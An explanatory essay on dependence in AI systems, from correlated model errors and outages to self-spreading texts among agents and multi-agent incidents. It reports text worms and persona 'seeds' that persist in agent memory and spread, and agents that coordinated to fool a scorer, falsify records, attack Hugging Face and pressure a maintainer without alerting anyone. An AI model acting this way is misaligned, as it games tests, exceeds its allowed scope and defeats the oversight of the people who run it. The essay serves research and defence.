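In March 2016 a programmer, Azer Koçulu, withdrew 273 packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript code, after the company running it gave one package's name to the messaging firm Kik. One of the 273 was left-pad, which adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a set length. By npm's account, its removal affected many thousands of projects, often through several layers of other packages, and requests began to fail at hundreds per minute.

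Another developer published code equivalent to left-pad within ten minutes, as version 1.0.0. Many requests still failed because a package called line-numbers, which some widely used tools relied on, required exactly version 0.0.3. The disruption lasted two and a half hours, until npm restored the original from a backup. An AI application can similarly depend on one version of a model if its operator has tuned its prompts to that version. A newer model may then break the application even if it is better in general.

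### Family trees of models

AI developers also build on one another's work by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced fine-tuning on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When developers upload a fine-tuned model, they can add a tag naming its parent, the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues collected the tags of 1.86 million models and used them to link fine-tuned models to their parents. They also recorded three other kinds of descendant: quantised models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights; and merges, which combine several models.

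One family tree of models starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Only two of Granite 3.1's 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own. Some lineages on the platform are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers used each model's metadata, which includes its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent.

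Laufer and colleagues attribute the resemblance between siblings to a tendency for children to change in the same direction. For siblings to match each other more often than they match their parent, the changes must also be frequent. Suppose each child has a chance $m$ of changing a trait, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$, and two siblings match with probability $(1-m)^2 + m^2$, which is larger only if $m$ is more than one half. Licences changed in 15 per cent of cases and tasks in 23 per cent, so much of the resemblance between siblings probably comes from other metadata, perhaps tags that fine-tuning software fills in automatically. Large families also have a large effect on the result, because a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings.

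The direction of change reflects what developers want. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the parent model's terms. Multilingual models had children that supported mainly English, and the children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

A derived model's metadata can't show whether it has its parent's faults, because that depends on the weights. A derived model also doesn't always need its parent once it has been made. A fine-tuned model normally comes with a full set of weights and would still work if its parent were deleted, whereas an adapter works only on top of its base model. Derived models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models with further general training and 4 per cent to quantised ones.

 

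### Models that call other models

A deployed system can also need another model every time it runs. The table lists four common roles.

| Role | What it does | If it stops | If it makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | chooses which model handles a request | requests reach no model | hard requests go to weak models |
| Retriever | finds documents for another model | the model has only its training to go on | the answer rests on the wrong documents |
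| Judge | scores or approves another model's output | work waits, or goes out unchecked | faulty work passes |
| Subagent | does part of a larger task | that part stays undone | the error enters the final result |

Operators notice quickly when a component stops, but mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

Dependence can develop unintentionally when a system saves a little effort by doing less for itself. *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean, has little defence against hydrogen peroxide, which sunlight produces in seawater. In sterile seawater, a few hours of sun produce enough to kill it. It survives in the open ocean because other microbes break down the peroxide to protect themselves, which lowers the concentration in the surrounding water.

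*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) argues that the microbe's ancestors had a gene for this defence and lost it because the loss saved about 0.2 per cent of the iron each cell needs. The paper calculates that even this small advantage could let a mutant spread from a single cell to 99 per cent of the microbe's world population in under 125 years. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid but someone has to hold.

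The hypothesis applies to necessary functions that consume resources and are leaky, meaning that some of the benefit escapes to neighbours. Species keep losing such a function as long as the resources saved outweigh the harm. As the helpers that still perform it become scarce, the harm grows and the losses stop. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* emphasises that these helpers are passive and do not cooperate. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, bacteria that could not make an amino acid outgrew their neighbours only when researchers added the amino acid or when the neighbours leaked more than a threshold amount.

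An operator can face a similar choice. Suppose it costs 2 per task to keep an ability in a system. A partner offers the same ability for free but fails on 1 task in 100, and each failure costs 100. Relying on the partner costs $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ per task on average, so dropping the ability saves 1 per task. The saving lasts as long as the partner fails on fewer than 2 tasks in 100.

Dropping the ability also lets the partner charge more. Beforehand, the operator would pay at most 1 per task. Suppose that rebuilding the ability would cost 5,000 and the operator expects 10,000 more tasks. Going back would then cost 2.5 per task, including 0.5 for rebuilding, so the partner can charge up to 1.5. At that price, fees and failures cost the operator 2.5 per task, compared with 2 if it had kept the ability. Each further ability the operator drops gives the partner another chance to raise its price.

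An AI provider can raise its price or withhold its service, which the microbes that remove hydrogen peroxide cannot do. In the ocean, help also becomes scarcer as more species rely on it, which limits how many can do so. Dependence on an AI provider may have no such limit, because a provider with enough computing power can serve a thousand customers as well as ten. Its customers therefore get little warning that nobody else has kept the ability either.

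### Five components or one

Suppose a system has five components, and each works 99 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five work at the same time $0.99^5 \approx 95.1$ per cent of the time. If all five run on one base model, and only the base model ever fails, they all work 99 per cent of the time.

| | Independent components | One shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| All five work | 95.1% | 99% |
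| One fails | 4.8% | never |
| Two to four fail | 0.1% | never |
| All five fail | 1 time in 10 billion | 1% |

Sharing a base model is better when the system needs every component, as when a router, a retriever and a writer work in sequence, but much worse when the components are meant to back one another up. Five reviewers on one base model would all be unavailable at once 1 per cent of the time, leaving the operator no other reviewer to switch to.

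### Different models, same mistakes

The same reasoning applies to wrong answers, except that models from different companies may not be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
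|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

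Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would make up a larger share of apparent errors for more accurate models.

Shared errors still matter in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Unlike preference leakage, this can happen even when the judge did not train the model it grades. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the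 firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

Later studies point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote could not identify which.
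- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that is unavoidable. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, they are off by the same amount although neither reasoned badly.

Copies of one model, which tend to make identical choices, add even less. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation $\rho$, together they are worth about

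$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them worth 1.4. By this formula, even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5.

An operator who adds a second provider therefore gets more protection against outages than against errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity and recommends measuring the models' behavior instead.

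### Outages and withdrawals

A second model from the same provider may not protect against outages. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable, Sonnet, Opus, Mythos and Haiku models all returned more errors than usual during an incident that lasted 1 hour 18 minutes. An agent set to fall back from Opus to Haiku could have met errors on both.

Providers can also fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", but nobody has confirmed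 a common cause.

Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, gave the clearest sign of dependence that day. Its developer blamed the tool's problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using several providers did not protect Cursor when two of them failed at the same time.

A provider can also withdraw a model for good, either by retiring it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.7, or by cutting off a customer. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. The decision was unrelated to how well the models worked in Cursor.

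Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of its traffic (quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). A system can depend heavily on a small component, as the programs that failed without left-pad did, but Cursor's substitutes, including Claude and its own models, protect it. Customers can also connect their own OpenAI accounts, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that this does not work for autocomplete or background agents. Unlike left-pad's users, who had no warning, Cursor had 76 days' notice of the proposed date.

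## Can an instruction or a persona live as a parasite on AI agents?

An agent that works with other systems has to read what they send. A language model receives its operator's instructions, its own notes, web pages and other agents' messages as one stretch of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. A passage that contains instructions to save it and send it on reproduces when an agent follows them.

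If we measure benefit by the number of copies, a text benefits whenever an agent passes it on. The type of relationship depends on how the text affects the agent. A tip that helps agents fix a common bug is a mutualist, and a harmless joke is a commensal. A text that diverts agents from their operators' tasks is a parasite, and the agents are its hosts.

| Stage | What happens | What can interrupt it |
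|---|---|---|
| Entry | an agent reads the text and accepts it as an instruction or a belief | the model refuses |
| Persistence | the agent saves the text where it will read it again | the operator wipes the memory or locks the files |
| Transmission | the agent sends the text to others | the agent meets few others, or rewords the text until it no longer works |
| Cost | the agent wastes tokens, neglects its task or does damage | the operator limits what the agent can do |

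Many agents start each session without the previous conversation, so a text that is never saved to a file has only one conversation in which to spread. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm the text can cause, but doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading.

### Worms on agent platforms

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm made of text that spread between AI email assistants. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that those assistants were simplified and that the worm never gained lasting control of them. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that harmful prompts could copy themselves between connected agents, and called this prompt infection.

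Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, which had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. On an isolated network, they ran 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions. A trial succeeded only if the infecting text stayed in the agent's files, took effect after a restart and got passed on. This happened in 63 per cent of trials, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax M2.5. In 90 further runs that tracked a saved text through five restarts, no agent removed it.

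The researchers followed chains of infection for up to five hops, where each hop is one agent infecting the next. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when the text travelled as a web page and 4.8 when it travelled as an add-on file. They averaged only 3.0 when agents had to write the text out themselves, because their wording became vaguer with each retelling.

Some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the text on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. They resemble vaccinated birds that still spread Marek's disease.

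The researchers also projected what would happen among 40,000 agents. Suppose each infected agent meets $k$ others per cycle, infects each with probability $a$, and has a probability $\gamma$ of being cleaned up. In their model, the text dies out if

$$(1+ka)(1-\gamma) < 1.$$

They assumed $k = 5$. The table uses their equations with $a = 0.40$, the rate for the most resistant model, and adds two lower contact rates.

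| Agents met per cycle | 5% cleaned per cycle | 30% cleaned | 50% cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% stay infected | 68% | 37% |
| 1 | 85% | dies out | dies out |
| 0.1 | dies out | dies out | dies out |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak. That is true at five contacts per cycle, but the outcome depends strongly on how often agents meet, and their experiments did not measure this for real OpenClaw agents.

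They found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which confines an agent to a closed environment, stopped the attack entirely. However, none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

Using different platforms isn't enough protection either. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three open-source platforms, which it leaves unnamed while the developers work on fixes. In these tests, a text spread over three hops between different platforms without being adapted to each one.

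Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading a file is a greater danger than changing one, though security engineers usually worry most about who can change it. Saved text does nothing until the agent reads it again, and then it can influence everything the agent does next. Their defence tracks text that came from outside and prevents the agent from rereading a saved copy while it can still take risky actions. They prove that no text can complete the cycle through stored files under these rules, and report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. The guarantee depends on the software correctly labelling everything that came from outside.

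### Ideas that agents pass on in conversation

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that spread because agents find them persuasive. They used a language model to write and repeatedly revise such texts, keeping those that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One agent's prompt gave it a belief and instructed it to win over the others, which it could do only by sending messages. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the belief.

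In one group running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email access. Their operator had not asked for any of this. Such cases suggest parasitism, but a removal test would also have to compare how much assigned work the agents finished with and without the whale messages.

Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Obvious harm made spreading harder because some models refused to cooperate, contrary to what the trade-off hypothesis assumes for biological parasites. Selection should then favour texts that are harmless or whose harm is hard to see.

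The second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversation afterwards, so a text could be passed on only through their files. Some beliefs survived ten hops. In other chains the text kept spreading but its message changed. One text began by promoting American dominance and ended up being about agents' dependence on their Linux computers. The content changed much less when agents copied a text word for word.

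Where a text was stored made a large difference to its spread if it asked agents to perform an action. When the text was in the file that defines an agent's character, which the agent reads at the start of every session, 55 per cent of attempts to infect another agent succeeded. When it was in another file, only 17 per cent did, mostly because the agent carrying the text never tried to pass it on.

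Papadopoulos and colleagues found several things that reduced the spread:

- A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even against texts that the researchers had tried to evolve to overcome it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the text.
- Agents with tasks to do were less likely to spread a text, mainly because carriers got distracted and forgot about it.
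- Agents trusted messages less when they believed they were on a social network. In a simulated version of Moltbook, conversation alone never produced a successful spread, and the real site's records showed several attempts but no great success.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), calls these risks "currently easy to mitigate", but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really arise and spread among agents. His caution is reasonable because the researchers evolved their texts on only two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a text that arose among other agents might spread differently.

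### Goals that outlast a session

A text can also pass from an agent to its successors. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with misaligned goals wrote those goals into memory, and later agents inherited them. Every leading model tested did this in at least some runs. It happened in 18 per cent of runs even when the first agent had misaligned values but no explicit goal or instruction to spread them. The goals lasted through 100 unrelated sessions and passed to more capable models that took over the memory.

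| Defence | Runs in which the goal spread |
|---|---|
| none | 71% |
| a Claude Opus model checks the memory | 34% |
| no memory | 11% |

Removing the memory did not completely stop the spread, because agents used ordinary files instead. These results are much less reassuring than those for the short warning. This may be because an agent has more reason to trust notes that appear to be its own than messages from a stranger.

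The researchers chose the goals, which had not gone through many generations of selection, so there is little reason to assume the mildness that biologists expect from vertical transmission.

A group of agents can also change its opinion without any self-copying text. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers added agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50. Once these agents exceeded a critical share, the others adopted their opinion and kept it after the fixed-opinion agents had gone. Each agent went along because the others did, so a filter that looks for self-copying instructions would not catch the change.

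### Associations with no visible message

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias could spread without any agent mentioning it. Some numbers make a particular model more likely to favour an unrelated thing, much as number sequences passed on a liking for owls in the subliminal learning experiments. For one model, 613 was linked to lions. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and share that preference with the next agent, which then talked to the one after it, and so on down the chain. Finally, they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

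The agents named lions more often than before, even though the researchers had removed the few conversations that mentioned the animal. The effect weakened with distance from the first agent but was still present at the end of the chain. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also made agents name lions more often, so a comparison with agents that had not talked would have exaggerated the effect. In a second test, some numbers made other agents in the chain less truthful when they answered questions about common misconceptions.

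Anderson considers this route much harder to filter than open persuasion, because a monitor searching the messages for mentions of lions would find none. But the experiments used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the numbers were visible in the messages. As with subliminal learning, an agent running on a different model might repeat 613 without coming to prefer lions. Because the bias weakens as it passes from agent to agent, it would probably fade in a long chain, unlike a text that agents copy exactly.

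### Personas that spread through people

People can carry text between AI systems too. A chatbot writes a prompt, its user posts it online, and other people paste it into their own chatbots.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what was happening to people who seemed to have developed psychosis after using chatbots. She found a wider pattern, usually without psychosis, of chatbots adopting personas that talked about spirals, consciousness and their own continued existence. These "Spiral Personas", as she called them, were almost absent before January 2025 and became much more common that April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

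Users typically reported that their AI had "awakened", then posted its manifestos. Many later shared what Lopez calls seeds, prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other chatbots. Some also made spores, collections of text that let someone re-create a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half of her attempts produced a similar persona.

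She judged most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs. Others seemed harmless. The effects she describes range from preventing a suicide to causing one.

Public posts are weak evidence for how common or how harmful these personas are, because they leave out people who keep a persona to themselves and overrepresent people whose personas encourage posting. Lopez found few full transcripts, so she usually couldn't see how a persona began or who had suggested what. She lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but her search had no comparison group, and those traits may be common among people who post in these forums anyway. She says it is "still not clear" what she was looking at. Her trial of the seeds is better evidence because others can repeat it, but it tests only one step of the cycle.

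### Does the route of transmission predict the harm?

Douglas (2026) asks in *Persona Parasitology* what we should expect to see if these personas really are parasites. He argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people.

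He mainly argues that how a pattern spreads should predict its virulence, because each route requires something different of the person.

| Route | What the person has to do | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | keep coming back | low, perhaps mutualism |
| Recruiting online | stay well enough to post | higher |
| Entering the training data of future models | upload the text once | highest |
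| Direct exchange between AI systems | nothing | unclear, but nothing selects against it |

This builds on one of the better-supported findings about virulence in biology, that it depends on the transmission route. But the argument in the first row is missing a step. A persona that stays with one person for months hasn't spread to anyone, so selection can't act on it. It does reproduce if the person re-creates it each time a company replaces the model. That resembles vertical transmission and would give Douglas a better reason to expect the persona to be mild.

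The prediction is also hard to check from public posts, because he expects the least harm in private relationships, which Lopez was least likely to find.

Douglas lists several ways the comparison with biology may fail. Patterns of text can mix freely, so separate strains may not stay separate. Language models can reason about what will spread, whereas a virus relies on chance mutations. Companies replace models every few months, which may wipe out whole lineages. People also control the training and the platforms, so they can change the environment in which the patterns spread.

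### What continued uniformity would mean

He also predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to its own route. If the personas still have the same behaviour, style and audience in late 2026, that counts against strong selection. The parasite comparison would be less useful if individual personas use many routes at once.

Douglas warns that there may be too few generations for a result, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a new strain starts as 1 per cent of the total and leaves a fraction $s$ more copies per generation than the others. It makes up half the total after

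$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1+s)}$$

generations. With a 10 per cent advantage, that takes 48 generations. Even at one generation a week, there are only about 40 between February and late November. A strain that left twice as many copies would need only 7. Continued uniformity would therefore be evidence against very large advantages, but not against modest ones.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide indirect evidence that complicates the test further. Many of the texts they evolved shared a language of resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes", similar to the style Lopez described. To find out whether selection had produced this style, they asked the same model to write new texts without any selection.

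| Theme | New texts | Evolved texts |
|---|---|---|
| consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| protocols | 85% | 93% |
| science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
| resonance | 29% | 22% |
| convergence | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, and nearly all the other models tested had similar tendencies. Removing the themes tended to make texts spread less well, though some still spread well.

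Personas could therefore keep looking alike because models keep producing the same style, even if selection is changing how they spread. This could also explain why they express a shared concern with continuity, which Douglas expects selection to favour. Style is thus a poor basis for judging the test. It would be better to repeat Lopez's search, include people who keep their personas private, and compare how each persona spreads with what happens to its user.

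### Agents made of text files

A spore lets someone re-create a chatbot's persona, and OpenClaw agents already consist largely of such files. A few text files set an agent's character and working rules and store its memories, and the model that reads them can be replaced. The writer eggsyntax has drawn attention to agents like these, whose identity is a small set of copyable text files. Anyone who copies the files to another computer and connects them to a model has a second agent with the same character and memories, without copying the model's weights.

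When a self-spreading text sits among another agent's files, that agent is the host. When the files make up the whole agent, the host is whoever provides the computer and pays for the model. The relation can be mutualistic if an operator starts a copy because it does useful work. If a copy runs on someone's account without their knowledge, the account holder bears the cost and the relation is parasitic.

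The experiments on self-spreading text come close to producing a parasitic persona. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace their whole character file with an incoming text, which left a different character in control of the same computer and tools. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often. Misaligned goals also survived when a more capable model inherited an agent's memory, so upgrading the model may not remove a problem stored in the agent's files.

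In those experiments, however, the researchers supplied every computer and every model. Copied files do nothing until someone or something runs them, so to spread on its own, an agent would also have to obtain a computer and pay for access to a model.

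## Can AI agents help one another at the expense of the people who run them?

When a copied agent runs on a stranger's account, the stranger pays for it. Agents can also help one another at a third party's expense, which a sign table with only two parties doesn't show.

### Adding a third party

The table below adds a third party, either the operator or an outsider. The examples are hypothetical, except that sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment did agree on minimum prices.

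| Agent A | Agent B | Third party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain | gain | operator gains | A coding agent and a testing agent finish more work together |
| gain | gain | operator loses | A reviewing agent approves code unread, and both agents score higher |
| gain | gain | outsider loses | Two selling agents agree on a minimum price, and buyers pay it |
| loss | gain | operator loses | An agent gives up its own task to help another cheat |

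The first three rows are all cases of mutualism between the agents. In the second and third rows, the agents may also be parasites on the third party if they gain from a lasting association with it. An operator can easily become a host for such parasites because it keeps supplying the model and computing power.

We can use the removal test to find out whether cooperation causes the operator's loss, by comparing results with and without contact between the agents. Suppose a coding agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewing agent that cannot talk to it stops 15 of the faulty ones, so the operator ships 5 faults. If the two can talk and agree that the reviewer will approve everything, the operator ships all 20, and their cooperation caused the extra 15. But if the reviewer would have approved everything without any contact, the loss comes from a bad reviewer and not from cooperation.

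### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI found a way to contact one another and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

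The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there.

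By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 July until the company shut them out two days later. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

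The agents worked out within hours how to reconstruct their flags. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent several days trying to fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the reconstructed flags would have passed.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, though an agent could have several motives.

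| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| general exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent by solutions or records. These motives are hard to separate because an earlier agent's record might contain both a solution and clues about scoring. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for their analysis, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

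### What the agents gained from one another

The clearest gain was information that no agent could have obtained alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it could never observe its own scoring. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their runs had ended, which let the others learn part of how the scorer ran. The agents also shared tools, built modified versions of the programs they had to break into, and developed ways to falsify parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified parts in about 7 per cent of the records, and these were always small tests.

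It is less clear whether cooperation improved the agents' scores. As of 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. The reconstructed flags would have been enough to raise their scores, but Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Several experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, so coordinating agents recruited volunteers, often ones with little computing budget left. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their records by seeing a reconstructed flag. One volunteer with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

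That reasoning depends on whose success counts. Suppose a volunteer has a probability $p$ of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise the chances of $n$ other agents by $\delta$ each. If it cares only about its own score, it should refuse whenever $p$ is above zero. If it values every agent's success equally, it should accept when

$$n\delta > p.$$

If an agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing gives up that chance, and 300 others each gain a tenth of a percentage point as a result, the group gains 0.3 expected passes and loses 0.02. Recruiters used this kind of argument to pressure hesitant agents. When one agent that had promised to risk its run tried to delay, another told it that the results would save hundreds. The hesitant agent then appears to have decided to go ahead.

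Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to live off the others' work. But agents overwrote shared files, ignored requests to wait and sometimes mistook one another's identities, which led some to start signing messages cryptographically.

### Who paid

Hugging Face lost control of parts of its systems, and the agents copied private database records and code. They also took over a machine rented by another company's customer. OpenAI paid for the computing time, could no longer treat the agents' results as independent, and had parts of its own infrastructure compromised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

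The attack on Hugging Face was too brief to count as parasitism. OpenAI is more like a host, because its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. If agents that used the boards in training earned higher rewards, they were gaining from a lasting association at OpenAI's expense. The investigation did not cover training, so whether they earned higher rewards is unknown.

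None of the agents alerted a person. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered doing so, although many had noted that the attack was outside their task. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident therefore shows what these models would do in a permissive test, but is weaker evidence of how often such groups would succeed elsewhere.

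### Accounts left for other agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in its own tests that same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

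One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind, which later agents found and used. AISI does not report that the first agent got anything back. On that evidence the relationship was commensalism, since the later agents gained and the first was unaffected.

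The people affected were outsiders. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI cautions that it doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, a situation similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

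### Why did the agents cooperate?

One explanation is that developers had trained the models to work as subagents under a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training is an important reason its agents deferred to others. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator, and the way agents accepted assignments fits this explanation. But obedience doesn't explain why the first agent asked strangers for help. Anderson would also like to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, because its agents cooperated without permission too.

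A second possibility is contagion, in which agents join because they see others joining. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face. That looks like contagion, but every agent also learned of a promising new opportunity at about the same time, which could also explain the rise.

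There is better evidence that methods spread by copying. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify their records before any method was published, but the practice spread only after another agent posted a method with ready-made code. In another case, an agent inspected a colleague's mailbox on the board and then set up its own in the same format.

The agents may also have made the same choice independently because nearly all of them ran on one model. Two agents invented mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not know about the first. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that other agents had already started one. Similarly, 18 of 30 agents in Anthropic's experiment picked the same name for a branch of code.

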